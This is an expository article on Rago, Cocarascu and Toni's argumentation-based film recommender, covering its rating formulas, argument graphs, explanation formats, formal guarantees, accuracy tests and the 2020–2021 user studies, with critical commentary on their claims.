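# Antonio Rago's interactive argumentative explanations for recommendations, and the user studies that tested them

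## How the system turns film ratings into arguments

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a user will like items, such as films or songs, and suggests those with the highest predicted ratings. Users usually see the suggestions without the reasons for them. An argumentative explanation gives those reasons as points for and against an item. An interactive explanation also lets the user respond to these points, and a response such as "I don't care who directed it" changes later recommendations.

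Antonio Rago, Oana Cocarascu and Francesca Toni built a film recommender of this kind in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. They work on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a graph of arguments. Christos Bechlivanidis, an experimental psychologist at University College London, joined them for a 2020 paper, and David Lagnado, a psychologist at the same university, joined them for another in 2021. Rago is now a lecturer in computer science at King's College London, according to his staff page.

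The project began with *Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (2018), in which Rago, Cocarascu and Toni argued that users who do not know why a film was recommended cannot give the system useful corrections. The system then fails to adapt to their tastes, and they may stop following its suggestions. A low rating helps somewhat, but it does not show whether the user disliked the lead actor, the genre or something else. The researchers took their aims from a 2007 survey by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, which listed transparency, trust, accurate predictions and scrutability, meaning the user's ability to correct the system through its explanations. None of the systems in that survey achieved all four.

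### Recommendation and argumentation

Collaborative filtering, a common method, predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings it received from users with similar past ratings. Content-based filtering uses the properties of films the user already likes. The Imperial system combines the two. Many of the best performers in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, used a different technique, matrix factorisation, which describes each film by a row of numbers inferred from the data. Those numbers have no plain meaning, so the predictions are hard to explain.

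In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed treating arguments as points in a graph, with arrows showing which arguments attack which others. Later researchers added a second kind of arrow for support, and a graph with both kinds is called a bipolar argumentation framework. Others gave each argument a strength, a number that depends on the arguments attacking or supporting it.

"Argument" is used loosely here, without stated premises or a conclusion. Each film and each property of a film counts as an argument for the claim that the user would rate it highly, and its strength is its rating, or the system's estimate of one. Rago's general method starts with numbers that a model has already computed and derives attacks and supports from them. In *A Little of That Human Touch* (2024), he describes this as the reverse of the usual procedure, which starts with a graph of attacks and supports and computes strengths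 from it. The film recommender makes its recommendations by taking averages, and the graph describes those averages in terms that a user can follow and dispute.

### From ratings to predictions

*Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a set of films, a set of users and a set of aspects. An aspect is a property of a film, such as Audrey Hepburn or drama, and has exactly one type (actor, genre or director). Links join each film to its aspects. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and users can rate both films and aspects. Most of the possible ratings are missing, so the system predicts them.

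Every user also has a profile made up of constants:

- a type importance, μ, for each type, above 0 and up to 1, which sets how much actors, genres or directors matter to this user;
- a similarity, ω, from 0 to 1, for every other user;
- a single constant, φ, above 0 and up to 1, which sets how far the system relies on other people's ratings at all.

These constants can in principle differ between users, but in their tests on Netflix ratings, Rago and colleagues gave everyone the same starting values for type importance (0.8 for genres, 0.1 each for actors and directors) and for φ (0.7). With those settings, a film's predicted rating depends mostly on its genres. They computed the similarity between users from their film ratings and set it to zero for all but the 20 most similar users.

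The calculation has three stages. The first estimates how similar users rate a film. If n other people have rated film i, its weighted average rating is

ρ(i) = [ω(v₁) × R(v₁, i) + … + ω(vₙ) × R(vₙ, i)] / n

where R(v, i) is the rating that user v gave. The denominator is unusual. An ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, whereas this one divides by the number of raters, so people with low similarity pull the result towards zero. Suppose two people both rated a film 1, and their similarities are 1 and 0.2. The formula gives 0.6, where an ordinary weighted average would give 1. Applied to the letter with only 20 non-zero similarities, it could never put a film with 500 raters further from zero than 0.04.

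The second stage predicts a rating for each aspect. Which formula applies depends on the ratings available:

- If the user has rated the aspect, that rating stands.
- If neither the user nor any similar user has rated a film with that aspect, the prediction is 0.
- If only similar users have rated such films, the prediction is φ times the average of those films' ρ values.
- If only the user has rated such films, it is the plain average of the user's ratings.
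- If there are ratings of both kinds, it is (own average + φ × others' average) / (1 + φ). The others' average covers only films that the user has not rated.

If a user has rated one drama, at 1, and similar users' ratings of the other dramas average −0.5, then with φ at 0.7 the prediction for drama is (1 − 0.35) / 1.7, or about 0.38. The user's single rating outweighs the similar users' ratings, however many films those cover, because the formula combines averages without accounting for how many ratings went into each.

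The third stage predicts the film. For each type, the system averages the predicted ratings of the film's aspects of that type. This average is the type's contribution, c. The predicted rating is then the average of the contributions, weighted by importance:

P(i) = [μ(actor) × c(actor) + μ(genre) × c(genre) + …] / [μ(actor) + μ(genre) + …]

The system averages within each type first, so a long cast list does not outweigh a single director. If the user has already rated the film, that rating again takes precedence.

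### From predictions to a graph

To build the argument graph, the system first gives each link a direction. An arrow runs from an aspect to a film if the user has not rated the film. An arrow runs from a film to an aspect if the user has not rated the aspect and either the user or a person with non-zero similarity to the user has rated the film. No arrow points at anything the user has rated, because nothing else can change that rating.

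The system then labels each arrow as a support or an attack. An arrow from an aspect is a support if the aspect's predicted rating is positive and an attack if it is negative. The same rule applies to an arrow from a film, but it uses the user's own rating of the film or, if there is none, φ times the film's weighted average rating. Rago and colleagues do not use the film's predicted rating here because that would make the definition circular. The film's prediction depends on its aspects, whose predictions would then depend on the film's. A film the user has not seen can still support its lead actor based on other people's ratings, while the actor supports the film in turn.

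### The prediction for *Breakfast at Tiffany's*

In the 2020 paper's worked example, a user has rated three films: *My Fair Lady* at 1, *The Birds* at 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* at −0.8. Actors have an importance of 0.5 for this user and genres 0.8, and the example uses no other users' ratings. The system must predict a rating for *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, whose aspects in the example are Audrey Hepburn, drama and romance.

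Rago and colleagues print the predictions for the aspects as stars: 5 out of 5 for Hepburn, 3 for drama and 0.5 for romance. On an even scale from 0 to 5 stars, those are ratings of 1, 0.2 and −0.8. Only one set of links between the rated films and the aspects yields exactly these averages:

| Aspect | Type | Rated films with this aspect | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey Hepburn | actor | *My Fair Lady* (1) | 1 |
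| Drama | genre | *My Fair Lady* (1), *The Birds* (0.4), *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* (−0.8) | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 |
| Romance | genre | *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* (−0.8) | −0.8 |

These links also fit the remarks in the text that *My Fair Lady* has Hepburn and drama but not romance, and that lowering the rating of any of the three films lowers drama.

So *My Fair Lady* supports Hepburn and drama, *The Birds* supports drama, and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* attacks drama and romance. One level up, Hepburn and drama support *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, while romance attacks it.

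The actor contribution is 1, since Hepburn is the only actor in the example. The genre contribution is the average of 0.2 and −0.8, which is −0.3. The prediction follows:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × −0.3) / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.26 / 1.3 = 0.2

That is 3 stars, just on the positive side, so the system recommends the film. The result depends a good deal on the user's dislike of one French musical. Without romance among the film's aspects, the prediction would be about 0.51. The result also depends on the constants. If actors and genres mattered equally, the prediction would be 0.35. Hepburn's perfect score comes from a single film, which the user may have loved for the songs.

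An influence counts as a "support" if it would push the prediction above zero on its own, but adding it to other influences can still lower the prediction. Rago and his colleagues call this property weak balance, and both the 2018 and 2020 systems have it. Suppose the example also included Hepburn's co-star, George Peppard, with a predicted rating of 0.1. The graph would show him supporting the film because his rating is positive, but he would lower the actor contribution from 1 to 0.55 and the prediction for the film from 0.2 to about 0.03.

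### What changed from the 2018 system

The 2018 forerunner used the same films, aspects, types and profiles, but it differed in how it used other people's ratings in the calculation and in how many kinds of arrow its graph had.

In the 2018 version of the system, other users' ratings affected a film's predicted rating in two ways. They affected the film's aspects, as in the later system, and they also counted directly as an extra term in the film's average, beside actors, genres and directors. Rago and colleagues' 2018 paper uses the example of *Catch Me If You Can*, with every importance set to 1. One other user, with a similarity of 0.5, has rated the film 0.5, which gives a weighted average rating of 0.25. The actors contribute 0.584, the genres −0.5 and the director 0.5. The prediction is the sum of these four numbers divided by 4, or 0.209. (Rago and colleagues divide by 1.5 at two points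 where their constants require 2. Dividing by 2 gives a prediction of 0.219.) Under the 2020 formulas the same ratings give 0.229, and the other user affects the prediction only through one actor and one genre that the target user has not rated.

Rago and colleagues dropped the direct route from the 2020 system to keep explanations concise. The 2018 graph contains only films and aspects, so no argument in it represents the direct term. An explanation that listed every aspect of *Catch Me If You Can* would still have left out a quarter of the terms behind its rating. In the 2020 system, everything that affects an unrated film does so through an aspect that an explanation can name.

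The other change concerns aspects with a predicted rating of exactly zero, such as an actor whose films neither the user nor any similar user has rated. Such an aspect is no reason for or against a film, but it still affects the average. If a film has one actor at 1 and another at 0, the actors contribute 0.5, half of what the first would contribute alone. In 2018 the authors represented this effect with a third relation, neutralising, which moves an argument's strength towards the midpoint. They reasoned that it could not be an attack, because a film whose aspects are all neutral should come out at zero, not below.

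By 2020 they had removed the relation for neutral aspects because, they said, their method of interacting with users did not require it. Users would be correcting the reasons for and against a film, and a neutral aspect is neither. They also wanted to guarantee that an argument's strength always moves in the same direction as the strength of anything attacking or supporting it, which the older formulas could not do. An unknown actor still counts in the 2020 average, however, and still halves the contribution of a liked one. Because the graph no longer has an arrow for the unknown actor, it does not show users why a favourite star raised a film's predicted rating so little.

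## Explanations that users can answer, and what was shown without users

All the explanations in the 2020 system come from this graph. A user gets one by disagreeing with the system, either because it recommended a film they disliked or because it ruled out a film they like. They could rate the film instead, but the rating would count towards the average for every aspect of the film, even if they objected to only one. If the user in the worked example rated *Breakfast at Tiffany's* at −1, Hepburn's average would fall from 1 to 0, drama's from 0.2 to −0.1 and romance's from −0.8 to −0.9.

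### Three formats

The tabular explanation lists up to three aspects with their types and star ratings. It shows the film's strongest supporters when the user objects to a recommendation, and its strongest attackers when the user objects to the film being ruled out. For *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, the table of supporters has two rows, Audrey Hepburn with 5 stars and drama with 3. A table of attackers would have one row, romance with half a star. The user responds by changing a rating in the table. Rago and colleagues describe this format as using the graph's width, because it covers several aspects that bear directly on the film but does not show where their ratings come from.

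The textual explanation uses depth instead, following one chain of reasons from the type with the highest contribution to the strongest supporter of that type, and then to the film that most supports that aspect. In the example, the user reads that the system predicted they would like the film because of its actors, and that it inferred they like Hepburn from their liking for *My Fair Lady*. If the user had rated Hepburn directly, the chain would stop with her. If only similar users had rated the last film, the text would cite those users' opinion. For a film that the system ruled out, the chain runs through the lowest contribution and the strongest attackers.

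The conversational explanation contains the same chain and allows the same corrections, but the system shows each link only when the user asks for it.

The graph holds arguments on both sides, but each explanation uses only one side. A user who disliked *Breakfast at Tiffany's* does not learn from any of the three formats that the system had already counted romance against the film.

The system picks the type with the highest contribution before weighting by importance, so its explanation can credit a type that adds little to the predicted rating. Take the importance settings from the Netflix tests (0.8 for genres, 0.1 each for actors and directors) and a film whose actors contribute 0.5 and whose genres and director contribute 0.4 each. The explanation would credit the actors, although they supply only 0.05 of the predicted rating of 0.41, while genres supply 0.32. If the user replied that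 they did not care about actors and the system halved that importance, the prediction would move from 0.41 to about 0.405.

### A conversation about *Breakfast at Tiffany's*

The user starts the conversation by saying they disliked the film and asking why the system predicted they would like it. Actors contribute 1 and genres −0.3, so the system gives the actors as the reason. The user can reply that they don't care about a film's actors, which lowers the importance of actors in their profile, or ask why the system inferred that they like these actors.

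If the user asks, the system names Audrey Hepburn and says it only inferred that the user likes her. The user can deny this, which gives Hepburn a negative rating. If the user asks again instead, the system names *My Fair Lady*, which the user once rated 1. The user can reply that they dislike the film, and a negative rating replaces the old one. If the film's rating had come from similar users, the user could also have said that they don't care what other users think, which would lower φ, the constant for reliance on other people's ratings.

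Rago and colleagues specify the direction of each change but not its size. The table below uses sample values, and each change starts from the original prediction of 0.2. *Breakfast at Tiffany's* is still unrated in the table, so the results also apply to any other unrated film with the same three aspects.

| Reply | Change | Calculation | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't care about a movie's actors" | Actor importance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | (0.1 × 1 − 0.24) / 0.9 | about −0.16 |
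| "I dislike Audrey Hepburn" | Hepburn gets a rating of −0.5 | (0.5 × −0.5 − 0.24) / 1.3 | about −0.38 |
| "I dislike *My Fair Lady*" | Its rating changes from 1 to −1 | (0.5 × −1 + 0.8 × −0.63) / 1.3 | about −0.77 |

Correcting *My Fair Lady* has the largest effect because the film supported two aspects, Hepburn and drama. Hepburn drops to −1 and drama to about −0.47, which lowers the genre contribution from −0.3 to about −0.63. The correction also lowers the prediction for every unrated drama, with or without Hepburn. Rating Hepburn affects only her films, while cutting the importance of actors can affect every film the user has not rated.

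The size of a change determines whether the user gets the result they wanted. With actor importance at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the prediction would be about 0.05 and the system would still recommend the film. The importance has to fall below 0.24 for the recommendation to change. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025), Yin, Potyka and colleagues, including Rago and Toni, studied the general problem of finding weights that give an argument a desired strength. Their algorithm calculates how sensitive the argument's strength is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until it reaches the target. They tested it on artificial graphs built to resemble recommenders and neural networks. It is still unknown whether people would recognise the adjusted weights as their own preferences.

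### What the proofs guarantee

For feedback to make sense to users, they should be able to predict the effect of a correction. The main property that Rago and colleagues proved for this purpose, which they call fluid monotonicity, is that an argument's strength moves in the same direction as the strength of anything attacking or supporting it. The 2018 formulas lacked this property.

The film recommender departs from the usual treatment of attacks. In the graphs that Yin and colleagues study, strengths run from 0 to 1, and raising an attacker's starting score can never help its target. In the film recommender, an attacker is an argument with a negative strength. Raising romance from −0.8 to −0.2 weakens its attack on *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, so the film's prediction rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. Raising romance further, to 0.2, turns the attack into a support and brings the prediction to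 about 0.51. The word "fluid" refers to this change between attack and support when a rating crosses zero.

The proof has two cases, because every arrow joins an aspect and a film.

- **From an aspect to a film.** The user has not rated the film, so its prediction is a weighted average of the type contributions. The aspect appears in exactly one contribution, with a positive weight. Raising its rating therefore raises the film's prediction. In the example, Hepburn's weight is 0.5 / 1.3, so each 0.1 taken off her rating takes about 0.04 off the film's.
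- **From a film to an aspect.** The user has not rated the aspect, so its prediction comes from averages of film ratings. The film enters one of those averages with a positive weight, and raising its rating raises the aspect's prediction.

Three guarantees follow. When a user changes an aspect's rating in the table, the prediction for every unrated film with that aspect moves in the same direction. The same holds when the user corrects an aspect through the text or the conversation. When the user corrects a film, the predictions for its unrated aspects move.

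However, the proof sketch has a gap in the case of a film and its aspects. It assumes that the film stays in the same average, which is true of *My Fair Lady* because the user had already rated it. But a film that only similar users have rated moves from their average to the user's own when the user first rates it, and the aspect's predicted rating can then move in the wrong direction. Suppose an actor has made three films. The user rated one −0.3, and another user, with a similarity of 1, rated the others 0.9 and 0.8. With φ at 0.7, the actor's predicted rating is about 0.17. The system explains this by the film rated 0.9, and the user replies that they dislike that film and rates it −0.1. The actor's predicted rating then rises to about 0.21, because the new rating, though negative, raises the user's own average from −0.3, and the formula gives that average more weight than the other user's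 opinion.

Rago and colleagues proved a weaker result about the two replies that change constants. Cutting a type's importance shrinks that type's weighted contribution to every unrated film, but the film's prediction can still rise. Suppose actors contribute 0.2 to some other film and genres contribute 0.6. With the original importances of 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres, the prediction is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) / 1.3, or about 0.45. Cutting the actors' importance to 0.1 raises it to about 0.56, because the lower of the two contributions now has less weight.

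That rise is reasonable, since the user asked the system to pay less attention to actors, not to lower every rating. The prediction for the disputed film does fall as long as the types' contributions differ, because the system always cuts the type that contributes most.

Reducing φ does not guarantee this. Suppose the user rated one of an actor's films 0.5, and another user with a similarity of 1 rated two of the actor's other films 0.9 and −0.7. The system would cite the film rated 0.9. If the user rejected other people's opinions and φ fell from 0.7 to 0.35, the actor's prediction would rise from about 0.34 to 0.40, because the other user's rating of −0.7 had been lowering it.

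### Whether the recommendations improve

The proofs establish, at most, which way certain numbers move after certain replies. They do not establish that later recommendations will be closer to what the user would enjoy. Yet Rago and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2020 paper that the feedback mechanisms "guarantee that recommendations will improve with time", and Imperial College London's *Recommender System* web page similarly describes future recommendations as guaranteed to suit each user better.

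If the user would give 0.6 to another unrated film with the same three aspects as *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, the original prediction of 0.2 is off by 0.4. If the user then blames Hepburn for a film they disliked and rates her −0.5, the prediction for the second film drops to −0.38 and is off by 0.98. The system has responded as the proof requires, but it has become worse at predicting this user's taste. For predictions to improve, the user has to identify the real reason for their dislike and express it accurately enough for the correction to carry over to other films.

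The body of the 2020 paper is more cautious than its abstract. There Rago and colleagues "posit" that predictions will come closer to users' preferences as they interact more, but leave testing this to future work because it would need a large and complex user study. In a 2018 talk on the earlier system, they said that reducing the importance of actors would lower a film's rating, and posited that this would improve accuracy. By 2024 Rago claimed only that feedback is guaranteed to affect recommendations "intuitively". This is still slightly too strong for first-time film ratings, but it is much closer to what the proofs support.

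Work on a different system gives some evidence that feedback on explanations can help. In *ELIXIR*, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) used a recommender that explains why it recommends a film by naming others the user already likes. Users say whether they like the similarity between the recommended film and each film in the explanation, rather than correcting an actor or a genre. The system learns from these answers which hidden features to favour for that user.

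The researchers recruited 25 master's students in computer science. Each student listed 50 films they liked, judged 30 recommendations and their explanations, and later rated new recommendations made with different kinds of feedback. When the system learned only from likes and dislikes of the recommended films, the students liked 37% of its new top five. When it learned from the same amount of feedback on explanations, with one judgement per recommendation, they liked 59%. For books, the figures were 34% and 53%.

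For films, much of this gain seems to have come from asking users to compare pairs at all, rather than from the explanations. Ghazimatin and Saha Roy also asked the students to compare each recommended film with the least similar films from their own lists. With five comparisons per recommendation, the score was 50% with these films and 51% with the films used in the explanations. When the system also used ordinary likes, the difference was larger, at 49% and 54%.

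The students mentioned genre most often in their stated reasons, followed by content such as plot twists, then actors and directors. But the Imperial film recommender has no type for a film's story, so a user who disliked the story of *Breakfast at Tiffany's* could not say so in a reply. They would have to blame something else or give up on the explanation.

### Accuracy on rating data

Rago and colleagues tested the system's predictions separately, using existing ratings and no explanations or feedback. The ratings came from one Netflix dataset and two from MovieLens, a film-rating site. For each user with more than 30 ratings, they held back 30 and predicted them from the rest. For each user with 10 to 30, they held back 10, so users with exactly 10 ratings had none of their own left for the system to learn from.

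They compared the system with six standard methods, including nearest neighbours, which relies on similar users, and singular value decomposition (SVD), a form of matrix factorisation. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one star of the real rating.

| Ratings | Films | Users | Ratings predicted | Imperial system | Range of the six baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 528 | 4,772 | 86,180 | 86% | 84–88% |
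| MovieLens 100K | 1,239 | 943 | 23,210 | 84% | 82–87% |
| MovieLens development | 9,533 | 610 | 16,060 | 77% | 79–82% |

SVD was the best baseline on all three datasets. The Imperial system came second on the Netflix ratings, well ahead of the 2018 system, which scored 77%. It tied for second on MovieLens 100K but came last on the third dataset.

Counting a prediction as right when it is within one star is lenient on a five-star scale, since a program that always predicted 3 would be right about every film rated 2, 3 or 4. Average error is a stricter measure, and the system's average error differed from SVD's by 0.05 stars on Netflix, 0.08 on MovieLens 100K and 0.09 on the development set. Rago and colleagues left the baselines on their default settings but gave their own system different constants for the Netflix and MovieLens data. Tuning might have helped the baselines.

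Those constants gave genres 75 to 80% of the weight, which limits what the test can show about the explanations. On Netflix, actors and directors together could shift a prediction by at most 0.2 in either direction on a scale from −1 to 1. The system's accuracy there therefore comes mostly from predicting ratings from genres, and Hepburn could not have had nearly as much influence as she does in the worked example. The results were respectable for 2020 and support the modest conclusion that a system whose reasoning users can follow need not be far less accurate than the standard methods of the time. Nearest neighbours, which Rago and colleagues acknowledge is arguably explainable too, scored 85%, 83% and 79%.

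Zhong and Negre (2024), in *When factorization meets argumentation*, object that the Imperial recommenders have limited performance and that explaining a recommendation means extracting a smaller graph from a large one. Their alternative, CA-FATA, learns from the data how much each type matters to each user and accounts for the user's situation. They tested it on restaurant and bar reviews from Yelp and on records of app use from a service called Frappé. The Imperial method came last on both. Its root-mean-square error, a measure that penalises large mistakes, was 1.40 on Yelp, against 1.18 for plain matrix factorisation and 1.10 for CA-FATA, and 1.17 on Frappé, against 0.88 and 0.52.

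Zhong and Negre's comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the Imperial method because they gave every type the same importance of 0.1. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since CA-FATA's error on Yelp hardly changed when they gave every type equal importance in that system too. A better reason for caution is that neither dataset concerns films. On film ratings, the Imperial system's error by the same measure was only 0.04 to 0.07 above that of SVD, while on Yelp and Frappé it was 0.22 and 0.29 above that of plain matrix factorisation. The criticism is fair for Yelp and Frappé, but on films the system fell only slightly, though consistently, short of the best baseline.

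The complaint about extracting graphs is weaker against the 2020 formats. One user's graph may contain thousands of films and aspects, but the table needs at most three of them and the text needs one aspect and one film, which the system finds by looking for the highest or lowest ratings. CA-FATA gives each recommendation its own small graph, containing only the item and its features, so nothing needs to be extracted, but the chain behind each feature is also lost. A user can still tell CA-FATA that they dislike romance and have its rating lowered. But that rating comes from multiplying learned numbers, not from a film such as *Umbrellas of Cherbourg* that the user could reconsider.

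## The user studies of 2020 and 2021

Tests on stored ratings cannot show whether people understand an explanation or trust a system more after reading one. Toni led the project behind the 2020 and 2021 papers, with Lagnado and Bechlivanidis as co-investigators, and its main purpose was to run experiments with people. According to Imperial College London's *HLC supported projects*, a web page on work supported by a UK network for human-like computing, the team wanted to find out which explanations are useful to people and whether people's feedback can improve the recommendations. They tested the explanations on people, but in both papers their argument that feedback can improve the recommendations is theoretical.

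*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of explainable AI papers that include tests with people at about 0.7%. Many of those tests were less demanding than the ones Rago and colleagues ran, because they only asked people whether something was explainable, yes or no, or compared an explanation with an obviously bad one.

### The 2020 experiment

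Rago and colleagues recruited 75 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person went through 70 films and gave one to five stars to those they had seen. If they had rated at least five films, the system predicted their ratings for other films. It then showed them the three films with the highest predicted ratings as films they would like and the three with the lowest as films they would dislike. Participants said how far they agreed with each prediction.

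Only participants who disagreed with a prediction received an explanation, since the formats were designed for that situation. Twenty-three received none because they had rated too few films or found nothing to disagree with. The researchers also excluded one person for nonsensical answers. The remaining 51 each saw two formats.

| First format | Second format | People |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Text | 17 |
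| Text | Table | 15 |
| Text | Conversation | 9 |
| Conversation | Text | 10 |

Everyone in the analysis had therefore just seen the system make what they considered a mistake, so the results may not apply to people who are happy with a recommendation and only curious about it.

Rago and colleagues called the study preliminary and noted some ways it differed from ordinary use. Participants did not watch the recommended films, although earlier research suggests that people can estimate fairly well how much they would enjoy a film. Mechanical Turk workers also have little at stake in a recommendation and a reason to finish quickly. The researchers thought this might favour the table and the text, which take less time than a conversation.

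### Understanding

Before and after their first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system works. The correct one was that it uses the ratings of the user and of similar users to infer how much the user likes particular aspects, and then finds films to match. Three others were partly correct:

- it suggests films similar to those the user liked;
- it builds a profile from the user's ratings;
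- it suggests films that people with similar ratings rated highly.

The other five answers counted as wrong: that the system picks the most popular films, that it picks films at random, that it matches plots, that it matches posters, and "I don't know". Participants also rated how well they felt they understood the system and how much they trusted it.

The table below gives the results with their p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

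| Measure | Change after an explanation | Differences between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Actual understanding | More correct answers (p < .001) | None found (p > .720) |
| Perceived understanding | None found (p > .547) | Text above table (p < .045); none found between text and conversation (p = .267) |
| Trust | Increase (p = .017) | None found (p > .122) |

More people could pick out the correct description after an explanation, but they did not feel that they understood the system any better. If Rago and colleagues had asked people only how well they understood it, they would have found no benefit.

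The test was fairly easy to pass, however. In the condensed wording that Rago and colleagues published, only the correct option mentions inferring how much the user likes different aspects. Someone who had just seen a table listing Audrey Hepburn and drama with star ratings could have recognised that option from the table alone. The table does not mention similar users, yet the researchers found no sign that people who saw it did worse than those who saw the text. Participants may have learned only that the system judges films by their actors, genres and directors. The researchers did not ask them what would happen to other films if they gave Hepburn a low rating, which is the kind of prediction that the proofs about feedback were meant to make possible.

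The groups were also too small to show whether one format taught people more than another. Since only the first explanation counted for this test, the results came from 17 people for the table, 24 for the text and 10 for the conversation. If half of a group of 10 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 19% to 81%. The study could easily have missed a large difference between the conversation and the text.

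The study also had no control group. Everyone answered the same question before and after an explanation, and some people may have changed their answers because being asked again made them reconsider. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely reason for the improvement, but it does not rule out this effect of repetition. Rago and colleagues could have checked for it by giving some participants no explanation, or an empty one, before asking again.

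A later experiment included both of those groups. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security payments in a series of made-up cases. During practice, everyone saw the correct answers. A third of the participants also received useful explanations, a third received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help.

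The people who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones (p = .0025), but the two groups found their explanations equally satisfying. This supports Rago and colleagues' decision to test actual understanding. The advantage of useful explanations over practice alone was less certain. It was significant when Shymanski and colleagues measured performance by the bonuses people earned (p = .036), but not by the size of their errors (p = .073). People can learn a good deal from using a system, so a before-and-after comparison may overestimate an explanation's effect.

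### Trust

The increase in trust is weaker evidence than the increase in correct answers. From the published figures, the average rise in trust works out to about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. The standard deviation here measures how much the changes varied from person to person.

The trust result is also close to the limit of significance. Rago and colleagues warned that the text's advantage over the table in perceived understanding might be due to chance, because they had made many comparisons, and the same caution applies to trust. A simple correction for the three before-and-after comparisons lowers the threshold from .05 to .0167. The trust result narrowly misses that threshold, though it would remain significant under some less strict corrections. The increase in correct answers easily meets the .0167 threshold.

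Even if the increase was real, the content of the explanations may not have caused it. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan a day's meals for their mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw real explanations of how the app used her details. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the details because they were necessary for the algorithm, and the other ten saw none.

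On four of the five statements about trust, the median answer was 4 out of 5 with both real and empty explanations. On the most direct statement, about trusting the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 5 with real explanations, 4 with empty ones and 3 with none. The explanations may also have affected people's choices. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions described salad as the food the mother liked least. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody without explanations did.

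With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive. Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers include an empty explanation for comparison, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. For the film recommender, an empty explanation might have been "We recommended *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because it matched your profile."

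Participants in the film study could also reply to the explanations. Someone who tells a system that it is wrong about Hepburn may trust it more because they had a say, regardless of what they learned from the explanation. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a group that read the explanations but could not reply.

Rago and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2020 paper that they "prove experimentally" that the explanations induce trust and provide "a high degree of transparency". In the conclusion they call the same findings "tentative" and say they require further studies. The conclusion is more accurate, because the study gives fairly good evidence that more people could identify how the system works after an explanation, but only weak evidence that the explanations themselves made people trust it more.

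### Which format people preferred

At the end, participants said which of their two formats they preferred for trust and which for satisfaction, or that they had no preference. Only 10% gave different answers to the two questions, so Rago and colleagues reported just the satisfaction results. Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and preferred the text to the conversation.

The researchers found the second preference somewhat surprising. Since the text and the conversation have the same content, the comparison isolates the effect of showing the reasons one at a time. Participants' comments suggested that they wanted all the information up front. Only 19 people took part in this comparison, all of them paid by the task, so it is hard to know whether people choosing a film for the evening would feel the same.

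The preference for the table is harder to interpret. Rago and colleagues treated it as a preference for width over depth, but the two formats also look different, and some people may have found a short table with stars easier to read. Showing the chain of reasons as a table, or the list of aspects as a sentence, would have separated the effect of content from that of layout. Nobody compared the table with the conversation, so the two results can't be combined into a ranking.

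In 18 of the 19 conversations, the user made two or more moves, which Rago and colleagues took as a sign that the format encourages interaction. Two moves is a low threshold, though. If the opening question counts as a move, any correction takes at least two, and disputing *My Fair Lady* takes four.

Few participants chose "no preference", and the rest were divided over which format they preferred. Rago and colleagues concluded that people like different kinds of explanations and that a system should support several styles. This is plausible, but the vote would also have been divided if people barely cared and picked a format almost at random. Asking the same people again about other films would show whether their preferences were stable.

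### The 2021 studies

*Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) reports further user studies. This account relies on the paper's abstract and Rago's 2024 summary of the findings. The researchers varied the characteristics of the explanations and found that users generally preferred more information, though their tastes differed. Rago adds in the summary that users understood and trusted the system more after explanations in any of the three formats.

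These findings agree with those of 2020 and make it less likely that the earlier gains were due to chance. But the same team ran both sets of studies with the same kind of recommender, so a weakness shared by both designs could have produced the same result twice.

The preference for more information is a new finding, because the formats tested in 2020 contained similar amounts. People who preferred the text to the conversation in 2020 were choosing to see the reasons at once rather than to see more of them. Random choices are also less likely to explain a general preference than a divided vote.

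Rago argues that users' varied tastes call for a method that can produce many kinds of explanation, and he conjectures that these tastes will matter even more when more is at stake than the choice of a film. The 2020 results give some reason for doubt, since the researchers found no difference between formats in actual understanding or trust. Letting users choose a format might please them without helping them understand the system. But offering the choice takes little extra work, because the system produces all three formats from the same graph.

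### Why people might want more information

Before working on the recommender, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado studied which explanations of everyday events people rate highly. Several philosophers hold that an explanation is better when it leaves out details that made no difference to the outcome. *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* (Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary people agree.

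They showed 61 people a news report about a landslide, followed by three explanations:

- an abstract one, which blamed fine soil particles, sparse vegetation and a steep slope;
- a concrete one, which gave exact figures for the same causes, such as a slope of 37 degrees;
- a padded one, which added irrelevant facts to the concrete version, such as the hill's distance from a lilac festival.

Participants gave the abstract explanation the lowest ratings. They rated the padded one about as highly as the concrete one, although they judged that the extra facts had little to do with causing the landslide. Another 61 people showed the same pattern with explanations of a poor strawberry harvest.

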